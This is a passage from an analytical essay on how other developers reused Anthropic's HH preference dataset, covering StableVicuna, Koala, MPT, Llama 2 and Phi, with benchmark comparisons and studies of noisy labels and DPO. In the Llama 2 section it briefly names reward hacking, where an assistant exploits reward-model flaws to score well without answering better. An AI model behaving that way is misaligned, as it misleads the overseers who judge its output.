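Finally, a firm that is already collecting its own preference data may add the HH pairs to its training mix because they are free. That counts as uptake, and the pairs may have a total effect on usability. Their counterfactual effect is probably small, since the firm's own data would soon have produced the same improvement. But if the firm was collecting only helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness pairs could still matter. Whether a release adds anything therefore depends on the developer's resources and on which part of the data it lacked.

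### What "mainly" requires

A4 is the claim that the gain in safety was smaller than the help to followers. Evidence of help comes in benchmark points, months and dollars, while evidence on safety comes in rates of harmful answers and in research findings. If a release raises an assistant's win rate by five points and cuts its harmful answers from 8% to 6%, someone has to decide how much each change is worth before judging which is larger.

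There is no accepted way to weigh gains in safety against gains in capability. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of slowing AI development, notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. In one of Gan's scenarios, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services under a policy that leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, against 75% at full speed. Gan reports the loss and the risk without converting one into the other. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* proposes that researchers improve a "safety-capabilities ratio". Such a ratio can rank two releases tested on the same benchmarks, but it can't show that either release was mainly about safety, because its size depends on the units and no particular value marks the point where safety outweighs capability.

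Sometimes it is unclear even whether a release helps or harms safety. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of whether their methods could help people misuse AI. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from human feedback, includes a broader statement of this kind, which covers the work's effect on capabilities. It expresses hope that better RLHF will help with alignment research, but warns that better reward models may also hasten existential risk from advanced AI.

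Several questions can be answered without a common scale. Evidence can bear directly on every premise except A4, and it can show whether one release did better than another on both safety and capability. It could even settle the main dispute if one side of the comparison were close to zero. For example, if followers could have got equally good data immediately, any real gain in safety would be enough for claim B.

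When both effects are substantial, the *Green Book* suggests calculating a switching value, the point at which a changed assumption would reverse the conclusion. Suppose the releases put followers six months ahead and cut the rate of harmful answers by two percentage points. Claim A's comparison then holds for anyone who gives a month of followers' progress more weight than a cut of a third of a percentage point in that rate. People will disagree about that weight, but they can at least see how much they disagree.

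## Open chat models trained on Anthropic's data

Other developers have used Anthropic's released data to build assistants, though in very different ways. This is easy to check because many developers list their training data when they publish a model.

### StableVicuna and trlX

In April 2023 Stability AI released StableVicuna, which it called the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF. The developers started from Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chat model based on Meta's LLaMA, and gave it another round of SFT on volunteer-written OpenAssistant conversations and nearly half a million answers generated by OpenAI's models. They did not use the HH dataset at this stage.

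The developers trained the reward model on 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's HH dataset, 348,718 from Stanford's SHP and 7,213 from OpenAssistant. HH supplied about 31% of the total, but about 96% of the comparisons that came from conversations with an assistant, because SHP compares Reddit comments. They then used PPO to train the chatbot against this reward model.

According to Stability AI, most open chatbots had stopped at instruction fine-tuning because RLHF was too complex. The company called the newly public preference datasets from OpenAssistant, Anthropic and Stanford, along with the trlX toolkit, the "backbone" of its StableVicuna model. CarperAI, the research group that trained the model, says in the model card *StableVicuna-13B* that it had not studied how the datasets affected the model's behaviour or toxicity.

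Counts of HH-trained models are unreliable because model cards don't always include HH in their dataset tags. The tags at the top of StableVicuna's card list only the three SFT datasets, and HH appears further down, in the description of the reward model.

trlX itself is an open toolkit for running RLHF on models of up to 70 billion parameters and more. To save memory, it lets developers freeze most of a model's layers, or train only small added components, which brings RLHF on a medium-sized model within reach of a single consumer graphics card.

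Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) tested their toolkit, *trlX*, by repeating Anthropic's helpfulness experiment on open base models with 160 million to 20 billion parameters. Using the helpful pairs from the base and rejection-sampled tranches, they ran SFT on the chosen answers and then trained reward models, the best of which picked the chosen answer in 72% of test pairs. They then ran PPO on 200,000 prompts, some written by an OpenAI model. At every size, human annotators preferred the PPO model to the SFT model at least 60% of the time. Havrilla and colleagues published all their models, including the reward models, whereas Anthropic had not released its reward models.

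In the replication, SFT on the chosen HH answers also lowered a pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter model's score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 15.1% to 2.7%. Applying PPO directly, without SFT, left the score at 14.9%. Havrilla and colleagues conclude that the "alignment tax" comes mainly from SFT. Some of the drop may reflect a chattier style of answering rather than lost knowledge, but it happened with the helpful half of the data, which one would expect to be fairly safe to imitate.

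### Koala learned from good and bad answers

*Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023), from the University of California, Berkeley, used both answers in each pair without a reward model. The team fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on a mixture of public data in which HH supplied about 160,000 of roughly 470,000 examples. They attached a positive marker to each chosen answer and a negative marker to each rejected one, following earlier work that used phrases such as "a helpful answer" and "an unhelpful answer". The model learned to write both kinds of answer, and the developers always supplied the positive marker when people used it.

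This is ordinary supervised training. It took six hours on one server with eight graphics processors, which the team priced at under $100 on a public cloud. Anthropic's warning against supervised training on HH applies here too, and the markers only partly address the problem. They discourage the model from copying rejected answers, but a chosen answer still gets the positive marker when it is merely the less harmful of two bad ones.

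Geng and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's HH dataset gave their model, Koala, "both capabilities and additional safety protections". They also said that its adversarial prompts were among the things they included to make Koala more robust and harmless.

It is unclear whether HH helped Koala. The team trained a second version, Koala-Distill, mainly on conversations and answers from ChatGPT, without HH and the four other open datasets. About 100 crowdworkers compared the two versions on two sets of 180 questions and slightly preferred Koala-Distill, though the difference may not be significant. Because the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the five datasets, HH might have helped while another dataset hurt.

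### MPT-7B and the commercial licence

In May 2023 MosaicML, since bought by Databricks, released MPT-7B, a base model that, unlike LLaMA, anyone could use commercially. MosaicML fine-tuned two assistants from it directly on HH text, a use Anthropic warns against in the dataset card.

For MPT-7B-Instruct, the company began with Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions and answers. Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B* explains that the developers liked Dolly's licence, which also allowed commercial use, but wanted more data, so they added a subset of HH. This quadrupled the dataset, meaning about three quarters of the examples came from Anthropic.

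Of the early models, this one fits claim A best. HH made up most of the fine-tuning data, and the developers cited its size and licence, not safety, as their reasons for adding it. But they offered little evidence of the result beyond saying that "anecdotally" the model followed instructions well.

MosaicML's *MPT-7B-Chat* (2023) was fine-tuned on five datasets, including Anthropic's HH dataset. The others included conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online and instructions written by OpenAI's models. The model has a non-commercial licence, but HH can't be the reason, since its own licence permits commercial use.

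Fine-tuning MPT-7B-Chat cost about $600, based on the training times on that model card and the hourly prices in the announcement, compared with about $200,000 for the base model. A developer with a base model could therefore add a chat assistant for a tiny fraction of what it had already spent, provided that someone else had paid for the training examples.

### How Meta used HH for Llama 2

Small teams had reason to use HH because it was free. Meta also used it for Llama 2-Chat, the family of open-weight assistants it released in July 2023, although the company could afford to collect its own data and eventually gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons.

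*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) reports that Meta got better results from supervised fine-tuning when it set aside millions of examples from other groups and used a smaller set of its own, which grew to 27,540. In the next stage, Meta used open preference datasets, including HH, to "bootstrap" its reward models while it was still collecting its own comparisons.

Meta wanted its annotators to compare answers from the latest version of Llama 2-Chat, to keep the reward models accurate. But training an assistant with RLHF requires a reward model, and training a reward model requires comparisons. A developer can bootstrap this process by training an early reward model on open data, using it to improve the assistant, and then collecting fresh comparisons of the improved assistant's answers.

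Meta collected its comparisons in 14 weekly batches, and for about the first five weeks Anthropic's public HH dataset was larger than Meta's own. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons, about a thirtieth of HH's 166,353. Meta's total reached 138,360 after five batches and 196,106 after six.

The final collection was very different. The table shows each source's share of the comparisons and its approximate share of the tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The token shares come from multiplying the number of each source's comparisons by their average length.

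| Source | Comparisons | Share of comparisons | Share of tokens | Average turns per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1,418,091 | 48.6% | 65% | 3.9 |
| Stack Exchange | 1,038,480 | 35.6% | 26% | 1.0 |
| OpenAI (summaries and WebGPT) | 189,958 | 6.5% | 4% | 1.0 |
| Anthropic HH | 166,353 | 5.7% | 2% | 3.0 |
| Stanford SHP | 74,882 | 2.6% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 | 1.1% | under 1% | 1.0 |

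HH makes up a smaller share of the tokens than of the comparisons because its conversations are shorter. Its helpful examples average about 250 tokens and its harmless ones about 150, compared with 800 for Meta's.

These shares probably understate how useful HH was to Meta in the early weeks. It was the only open dataset in the collection with multi-turn conversations, and the only one with a separate set of harmlessness comparisons. Stack Exchange supplied six times as many pairs, but a reward model trained on competing answers to single technical questions would have learned little about how an assistant should handle a hostile conversation. Touvron and colleagues don't report how much each open dataset contributed to the first reward models.

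Meta kept the open data even after it had plenty of its own. It saw no sign that the open data made its reward models worse at judging Llama 2-Chat, and hoped that more varied data would help them generalise and prevent reward hacking, in which the assistant exploits flaws in the reward model to score well without answering better. Neither reason for keeping HH shows how much it helped.

### The two Llama 2 reward models

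The shares in the table are of all the data Meta had available, not of the data used to train each reward model. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because it was hard for a single model to score both well, and mixed the data differently for each.

Meta trained the helpfulness model on all of its own helpfulness comparisons, plus what the paper calls "equal parts" of the remaining data, drawn from Meta's safety comparisons and the open datasets. HH makes up about 11% of the open comparisons. It supplied around 5% of the training mixture if half of the mixture came from a common pool of the remaining data, or closer to 3% if Meta's safety data and the open datasets each filled a quarter.

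Meta trained its safety reward model on all of its own safety comparisons and all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. These made up 90% of the mixture, and helpfulness data from Meta and the open datasets made up the other 10%. Including the helpfulness data especially improved the model's accuracy when both answers in a comparison were safe.

Anthropic's data probably made up much more of the safety mixture than its 5.7% share of the overall data. The paper doesn't give the number of Meta's safety comparisons, but one of its experiments used about 0.1 million safety samples and 0.9 million helpfulness samples. If Meta's comparisons were split the same way, about 142,000 concerned safety, and Anthropic's 43,966 harmless pairs would have supplied about 21% of the safety reward model's data. The estimate is rough, since the samples in that experiment may not correspond to comparisons.

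During PPO, Meta used the safety model's score as the reward if it had tagged the prompt as likely to produce an unsafe answer or if that score fell below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score. Anthropic's harmless pairs therefore had the most influence on risky conversations and very little on ordinary requests, such as one for a recipe.

The data also affected the smaller models indirectly. Meta performed rejection sampling only with its 70-billion-parameter assistant, and fine-tuned the smaller assistants on the highest-scoring answers. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat therefore learned partly from a larger model, which had itself learned from reward models trained in part on HH.

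Meta also used open preference data to check that Llama 2-Chat was not simply exploiting its own reward models. It trained a more general reward model on a range of open datasets and looked for disagreement between the scores, but had found none by the time it published.

### Later models kept the prompts and replaced the answers

By 2024 developers could use much stronger models to write training data, and the clearest later uses of HH did so. Microsoft's Phi models are the best-documented series. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) lists BeaverTails, a safety dataset from academics in China, and the datasets from Bai and colleagues' paper as material for safety post-training, "with modifications". The report cites that paper instead of naming the dataset, so a search for "hh-rlhf" would not find the reference.

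Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024) explain some of the modifications in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*. They had GPT-4 write new responses and applied a published method for converting items into instructions. They then mixed the safety data with other datasets and used it for both SFT and DPO. Having GPT-4 rewrite the responses partly addresses Anthropic's objection to SFT. It also means that, for those examples, the crowdworkers' choice between two answers had little effect on Phi-3. The part of HH that remained was mostly a large collection of people's attempts to provoke an assistant.

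Microsoft continued to use the data for at least another year. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) and *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) list the same two sources, again with modifications and alongside in-house datasets. For Phi-4-Mini, the developers also used GPT-4o-mini to translate the safety datasets into the other main languages the model supports. By March 2026, the company was naming different sources for a model that also handles images. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) lists four open safety datasets, and HH is not one of them.

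K2-65B, from the open-source project LLM360, is another full chat model with a detailed list of sources (it is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2). Its first chat version was easy to attack, so the developers built a safety dataset for SFT. *LLM360 K2* (2025) lists 44,849 entries from Anthropic's harmless base tranche and 38,961 from its red-team transcripts among the sources of harmful prompts. The developers collected the responses separately.

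The K2 team lists roughly 464,000 items, including some 51,000 prompts from its own annotators. Anthropic's two collections account for about 18% of the total. Their share in training may differ, since the list gives the size of each source but not how often the developers sampled it. K2 is still the clearest case of a chat model trained on the red-team transcripts, and its developers used them for safety, as Ganguli and colleagues had hoped.

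Rufus-Air, which pairs HH prompts with new answers, continues the same pattern into 2026. HH's prompts have gone out of date more slowly than its judgements, because requests for help with a crime or for ordinary advice are about as useful in training as they were in 2022.

StableVicuna and Llama 2 needed the crowdworkers' comparisons, the expensive part of HH. Later developers mainly needed varied prompts, which were easier to find elsewhere, and used the data chiefly for safety training. Later uptake is therefore weaker evidence than the 2023 uptake for claim A, that the release gave followers a way to build usable assistants.

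### Where developers don't name their data

For many open-weight models, public descriptions are too vague to show whether HH was used. *TuCo* (2025), a study of how fine-tuning affects individual answers, describes the post-training data of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma as a combination of public, private and synthetic material. HH was used for Llama 2, but this description doesn't show whether it was also used for Llama 3 or Gemma.

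Other developers name their sources without mentioning HH. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) lists four collections of safety prompts, none of them from Anthropic. Such a list is better evidence that a developer didn't use HH than no list at all, but it isn't conclusive, because datasets often contain parts of older ones. For example, *OpenGenAlign* (2025) describes Preference-700K, an open mixture for training reward models, as a combination of HH and seven other datasets.

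There is even less evidence on Chinese developers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), from the Chinese developer Skywork, reports a test of Anthropic's harmless pairs and red-team data for training a reward model. The resulting model averaged 44.8 across seven benchmarks, while one trained on a mixture from the open OLMo 2 project averaged 69.4. The comparison puts HH at a disadvantage because it leaves out the helpful half and most of the benchmarks test more than harmlessness. Still, it gives developers little reason to train a general reward model on the harmless half alone.

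*Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) used HH with Qwen3-8B-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. An outside experiment like this, or a test of the dataset, counts as use by researchers rather than as a chat model trained on HH. The paper is not evidence of how Alibaba trained its own Qwen assistants, or of how DeepSeek or Moonshot trained theirs. Whether the leading Chinese chat models used HH is unknown, so their popularity should not count towards A1.

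### Experiments on model-sharing sites

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, hosts many models whose names or descriptions mention HH. They differ from StableVicuna and Llama 2-Chat mainly in purpose. For example, the user xiaoqingsun004 made *Olmo-HH-Helpful* by taking the SFT version of OLMo 3 7B and training it with DPO on helpful pairs from the base tranche. The user also made four variants, each trained on the top or bottom half of the data as ranked by "gender equity" or "methodical rigor". This looks like an experiment on how the choice of data changes a model, especially since the Allen Institute for AI already offers a finished assistant built from the same SFT model.

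Published research contains many similar cases. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) calls HH "a standard benchmark for alignment research" and trains on about 71,000 of its pairs. *Human or Synthetic?* (November 2026) uses it as one of four human-made datasets in a study of what a fixed budget buys in post-training, and fine-tunes models on the chosen answers. Both papers use HH to compare training methods or data sources, and the models are a by-product.

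Download figures combine all these uses. The Hugging Face listing beside xiaoqingsun004's model shows about 31,900 downloads for HH, far more than the number of chat models known to use it. A download counts the same whether it comes from a student repeating a tutorial, a researcher testing a new variant of DPO or a company training a product, and an automated script can add many downloads.

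## How much the released data contributed to usable assistants

The developers of StableVicuna, MPT-7B-Instruct and Llama 2-Chat did not report how their assistants would have performed without the HH data. The best evidence on whether the released data made other developers' assistants more usable comes from researchers who trained one model on several preference datasets in turn. Most of these comparisons date from 2023 and 2024, so they cover models that newer ones have surpassed.

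### The same model with and without HH

For *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a team led by the Allen Institute for AI used DPO to train Tülu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 already trained with SFT, separately on each of 14 preference datasets. The team scored every model on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The table leaves out factual knowledge, which barely changed, but the averages include it.

| DPO data | Pairs | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Reasoning | Coding | Safety | Average |
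|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 44.2 | 56.6 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| HH | 158,530 | 45.4 | 65.6 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 93.1 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 45.2 | 60.3 | 48.2 | 46.5 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 20,465 | 50.8 | 58.5 | 50.2 | 45.9 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 52.8 | 69.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 91.9 | 61.0 |

HH raised the average by 1.3 points, while UltraFeedback, which uses GPT-4 ratings, raised it by 4.2. Most of the HH gain came from truthfulness, which the team measured with questions that invite popular misconceptions. On instruction following, the category closest to usability, HH added 1.2 points and UltraFeedback added 8.6. Reasoning and coding got slightly worse with HH.

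HH still had the best average of any dataset with human labels, but that ranking depends on the safety scores. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote on answers from two anonymous models. Its votes improved instruction following by 6.6 points and reasoning by 2.4, but lowered the safety score by more than 24. A developer who cared only about usability would probably have preferred the Arena votes.

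Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had already improved the model far more than any of these datasets did. It raised Llama 2's scores from 30.7 to 45.1 on coding, from 32.7 to 56.6 on truthfulness and from 32.7 to 91.8 on safety. The resulting model, Tülu 2, was already a working assistant before HH was used.

Neither dataset size nor the choice of algorithm explains the gap between HH and UltraFeedback. When HH was cut to 60,908 pairs to match the size of UltraFeedback, it averaged 57.8 with DPO and 57.9 with PPO, compared with 61.0 and 62.2 for UltraFeedback.

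The trlX replication provides more favourable evidence for HH, since people preferred its PPO models to its SFT models. But those SFT models were trained only on HH's own chosen answers, so they had much more room to improve than Tülu 2 did. HH probably helped the first open assistants more than later ones. A2 is therefore true of HH, but the measured gain in usability for a model with good SFT is about one point.

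### HH as training data for reward models

Many later projects used HH to train a reward model. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compared HH with three other permissively licensed datasets by training the same Llama 3 70B base model on each and testing the resulting reward models on RewardBench. This benchmark, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The model trained on HH got 73.9% right, compared with 79.1% for Open Assistant, 66.1% for the original HelpSteer and 88.8% for HelpSteer2, Nvidia's new dataset of about 10,000 pairs.

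The HH model scored higher than the HelpSteer2 model on ordinary chat, 94.4% to 91.3%, but only 54.6% on the harder chat comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. Training on HH seems to help a reward model pick out a clearly better reply, but not choose between two replies that both look good. By 2024 most competing drafts from a decent assistant looked good, which fits the Nvidia team's judgement that HH and similar datasets had become less relevant for the best models.

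The setup of Nvidia's comparison slightly favours its own dataset, HelpSteer2. Nvidia chose the learning rate for HelpSteer2 and used it for the other datasets too. HelpSteer2 also has separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, so its reward model learned from more than which of two answers was preferred.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compared HH with UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena votes and SafeRLHF, a safety-focused dataset from Peking University. They trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of different sizes. On RewardBench, more data from the same source usually didn't improve results, and 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH. HH led in one category, reasoning, at every sample size. Nvidia's HH model was weak at reasoning, but Shen, Sharma and Qin did not test its strongest rivals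 in that category, Open Assistant and HelpSteer2.

### Noisy labels, similar answers and short replies

The low agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers suggested that many HH labels were unreliable. To find these labels, Wang, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University trained ten reward models on the same HH pairs in different random orders and averaged their scores (*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, 2024). In about a quarter of the pairs, the rejected answer scored higher on average, even though all ten models had been trained on the opposite label.

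The team then sorted the pairs by how strongly the ten models favoured the chosen answer, and trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. On held-out HH pairs, models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and models trained on the next two were right about half the time. Only the remaining 60% of the data was useful for training. When the team swapped the labels in the lowest two tenths, those pairs became useful too, so many of the labels were probably backwards. GPT-4's judgements on held-out data support this. GPT-4 agreed with the human label for 96% of the 500 pairs where the models most strongly favoured the chosen answer, and for 16% of the 500 where they favoured it least.

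Some preference pairs have no right answer. In one, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running interests them, and the other asks what kind of program they want. The ten models scored the two replies almost identically.

Noisy labels may not have made assistants trained on the released data much less usable. When the Fudan team used reward models that corrected or discounted the doubtful labels, GPT-4 judged the resulting assistants clearly better on harmful prompts but only a little better on helpful ones. Shen and colleagues found reward models surprisingly tolerant of label errors. After they reversed 30% of the labels, reward models trained on HH kept 79% to 93% of their best accuracy, compared with 93% to 95% for those trained on UltraFeedback. The larger drop for HH is consistent with its labels already being noisier.

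The two answers in an HH pair are also much more alike than those in an UltraFeedback pair. Shen and colleagues measured this by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. Similar answers give a model less to learn from, but when the team trained only on dissimilar pairs, its smallest model benefited most clearly.

HH's replies are short as well. Bai and colleagues limited answers to 128 tokens, or under 100 words, in most of their RLHF training. Replies in HelpSteer2 average nearly 1,500 characters, or about 250 words. A reward model trained on HH would have had few examples of the essays, lesson plans and longer programs that people were requesting by 2024.

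### What a larger dataset adds

HH's size is one of the reasons MosaicML gave for using it, but extra comparisons add little once a developer has several thousand. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to the accuracy of their reward models on the helpful half of the data:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 72 + 1.5 \ln\frac{n}{80{,}000} + 0.7 \ln\frac{N}{100\text{ billion}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons and $N$ is the number of parameters in the reward model. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but it is almost certainly natural, because the team writes elsewhere in the appendices that log(64) is about 4.2. Doubling the data adds $1.5 \times \ln 2$, or about 1.0 percentage point. With base-10 logarithms it would add only 0.45 points. Doubling the size of the reward model adds about half a point.

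For a reward model with 100 billion parameters, the formula gives an accuracy of 72% with 80,000 comparisons and about 68.5% with 8,000. Guessing would score 50%, so a tenth of the data provides roughly five sixths of the improvement over guessing. Some of that improvement comes from the web comparisons on which Anthropic first trained its reward models, so a developer starting from a plain language model might need more data to reach the same accuracy.

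Other results also show small gains from more data. Shen and colleagues cite an estimated gain of 1.1 points for each doubling of OpenAI's summarisation comparisons. For Tülu 2, using all 158,530 HH pairs instead of 60,908 raised the DPO model's average by only 0.3 points and lowered its instruction-following score. A release a tenth the size of HH would probably have given later developers most of the same benefit, so a developer who wanted to replace HH needed thousands of new comparisons, not hundreds of thousands.

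### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023, other developers found a cheaper way to build chat assistants. They ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers from OpenAI's models, which didn't require preference pairs. Researchers at Stanford built Alpaca this way, and the Vicuna team used conversations that people had posted on ShareGPT, a website for sharing ChatGPT transcripts.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how well models could imitate ChatGPT by training GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on about 87,000 examples of its output. The examples came from public sources and included some 50,000 ShareGPT conversations. The base models often failed to follow instructions, but the imitation models stayed on task. About 70 crowdworkers compared the best imitation model with ChatGPT on 255 prompts and rated around 70% of its answers as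 equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

On tests of knowledge and coding, however, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, no matter how much ChatGPT output they trained on. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy, and crowdworkers often missed the errors. Starting from a larger base model improved both the ratings and the test scores. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that better base models matter most, but that imitation can replace annotating fine-tuning data when the base model is strong enough.

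These results reduce how much of the credit could belong to HH. Follower models got their knowledge from the base model and their conversational behaviour from copied answers, neither of which came from Anthropic. StableVicuna started from Vicuna, so HH can account for at most the difference between the two. The study is also a reason to be cautious about the trlX result, which relied on human preferences too and might partly reflect style.

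A developer could drop HH and still release a chat model, as MosaicML did in 2023. The training data for its first MPT-7B-Chat, released in May, included HH, but the data list for *MPT-7B-Chat-8k* (2023), released in July, does not. ShareGPT supplied 53% of the new mixture, and WizardLM and Camel, two collections of text generated by OpenAI's models, together supplied 39%. MosaicML used the same dataset for the larger MPT-30B-Chat. It published no test comparing the old and new mixtures, so HH may have been useful but replaced by something better.

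Imitation had a serious drawback for companies because, as Wang and colleagues at Nvidia point out, providers such as OpenAI forbid customers to use a model's output to develop competing models. HH avoided this problem because Anthropic released it itself, under an MIT licence. Both MPT chat models had non-commercial licences, while MPT-7B-Instruct, which MosaicML offered for commercial use, took most of its examples from HH. The case that the released data contributed a lot is therefore strongest for companies that wanted to sell an assistant in the first half of 2023.

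### HH as an example to copy

HH gave other developers a working example of a preference dataset that they could use to plan their own, a contribution benchmarks can't measure. It also showed that about 160,000 comparisons from lightly vetted crowdworkers were enough to train a useful reward model. Meta collected similar data for Llama 2 on a larger scale, with multi-turn conversations and separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety.

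It is hard to say how much of this was copying. Bai and colleagues' paper describes the same design, and OpenAI had published comparisons in 2020, so a developer could have learned most of it without downloading HH. The developers of some later datasets also rejected parts of the design. For HelpSteer2, Nvidia had at least three people rate each answer and discarded about half of the annotations.

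HH contributed directly to HelpSteer2, a dataset that made HH less useful. Many of HelpSteer2's prompts are conversations from ShareGPT, and Nvidia wanted to avoid using ChatGPT's replies for licensing reasons. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia therefore trained a model on conversations from HH and Open Assistant and used it to write the earlier assistant turns in the prompts.

Other developers seem to have used HH without knowing what was in it. Louis Castricato helped found CarperAI, the group that trained StableVicuna. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, from early 2024, he says that over the previous year he had heard many newcomers to RLHF say they had added the dataset because it was "safety" data and hoped for good behaviour, without really looking at it. Nearly three quarters of HH is about helpfulness. This is one person's recollection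 and he names nobody, but he was well placed to hear such stories. If he is right, some developers who list HH chose it for reasons unrelated to any benefit they had seen.

Castricato also explains why the benefit is hard to measure. He trained several models on the same preference dataset, each time with a different random tenth removed. The models behaved in visibly different ways, but he found the differences extremely hard to quantify and almost impossible to trace to particular missing examples. Lambert, who interviewed him, recalls that his team at Hugging Face considered a professionally written instruction dataset its most valuable, although it improved no benchmark scores. HH's effect on Tülu 2 could likewise be somewhat larger than the scores show.

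### What makes a preference pair useful

Research from 2025 and 2026 offers two explanations of why some preference datasets work better than others. Both imply that a current model would gain little from training on HH.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* attributes the benefit to the gap in quality, or delta, between the two answers. One of its experiments used a small Llama model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81, with nearly every word turned into a heading. The preferred answer in each pair had more headings than the rejected one, although both had fewer than the model's original average.

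The paper also proves a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier, which learns to prefer the labels of one teacher over those of a weaker one. Let $\alpha$ measure how closely a classifier matches a perfect one, with 1 meaning a perfect match. For a student $\alpha_0$, a better teacher $\alpha_c$ and a worse teacher $\alpha_r$, the useful part of the training signal is

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)$$

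Only the difference between the teachers matters, so both can be worse than the student. The signal shrinks as the student improves. If the teachers differ by 0.1, the signal is 0.075 for a student at 0.5 but only 0.019 for a student at 0.9. Errors that the teachers happen to share with the student add a second term that can cancel the benefit, though this rarely happens when the classifier has many inputs.

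To test the idea on language models, the team made 21 datasets by pairing answers from larger and smaller Qwen models. Wider quality gaps between the paired answers gave better results up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, after which the gains levelled off. However, pairing the largest model with the second or third largest made the student worse, possibly because DPO taught it to avoid rejected answers that were better than its own.

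In this recipe, the larger model reliably writes better answers on average. HH has no such guarantee, because in its base tranche one model wrote both answers and only a crowdworker's choice separated them. If the answers are alike and a quarter of the labels are wrong, the average gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers must be small.

Pan and colleagues attribute the benefit to the chosen answers instead. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, against the seven to nine points that better chosen answers brought. They also derive the model that DPO would produce if training worked perfectly:

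$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y|x)}{\pi_r(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Here $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ are the probabilities of an answer appearing as chosen and as rejected. If labels are random, the two are equal, so the fraction is 1 and the model doesn't change. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and some kind of answer is 10% more common among the chosen ones, its probability relative to the starting model grows by a factor of $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6, before rescaling. This would explain the sharp increase in headings. It also suggests that a model trained on a noisy dataset mainly learns whatever the chosen answers consistently have in common.

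The two explanations are closer than they look. Both teams started from the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model. The small Qwen model that wrote the best "weak" chosen answers averaged 57.5 over 11 benchmarks, about the same as the Tülu model's 57.2. On AlpacaEval 2, where the quality of the chosen answers mattered most, the Qwen model scored 17.8 against 12.2, so on that benchmark the Tülu model was learning from a stronger model. HH compares poorly by either standard, because its chosen answers come from 2022 models and are often hardly better than the rejected ones.

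Developers have since adopted this approach. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes how the Olmo 3 team deliberately included weak models when generating answers, used the worst answer as the rejected one, and added pairs built from a larger and a smaller model. The developers of SmolLM3, another open model, arrived at a similar method. The new data also caused problems, such as assistants that introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Results also depended on the preceding stage. One SFT model scored lower than another before DPO but much higher after it, so the 1.3 points HH added to Tülu 2 might not carry over to a different starting model.

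## Open reward models and the newer preference datasets

Unlike a preference dataset, which covers only answers that someone has already judged, a trained reward model can score new answers from a developer's own model. A small team can therefore use one to make new preference pairs or run reinforcement learning without hiring judges.

The benefit can be large. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a team at Skywork AI fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B, then ran reinforcement learning against its best new reward model. The average score on four chat benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 40.9, slightly above the 40.2 of Meta's own assistant built from the same base model. The same reward model raised a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B from 40.0 to 52.3, compared with 51.2 for Alibaba's assistant. But when the team used Skywork's 2024 reward model of the same size, the Llama model scored 31.6, lower than before reinforcement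 learning. A developer using another team's reward model therefore needs to know whether its scores will be reliable for the developer's own model's answers.

### Why scores transfer badly

Meta ran an early test of this while building Llama 2-Chat. Its annotators compared pairs of the assistant's answers, and the team checked how often various reward models scored the same answer higher. It ran the same check on other groups' datasets. The table gives the percentage of agreement; random guessing would give 50%.

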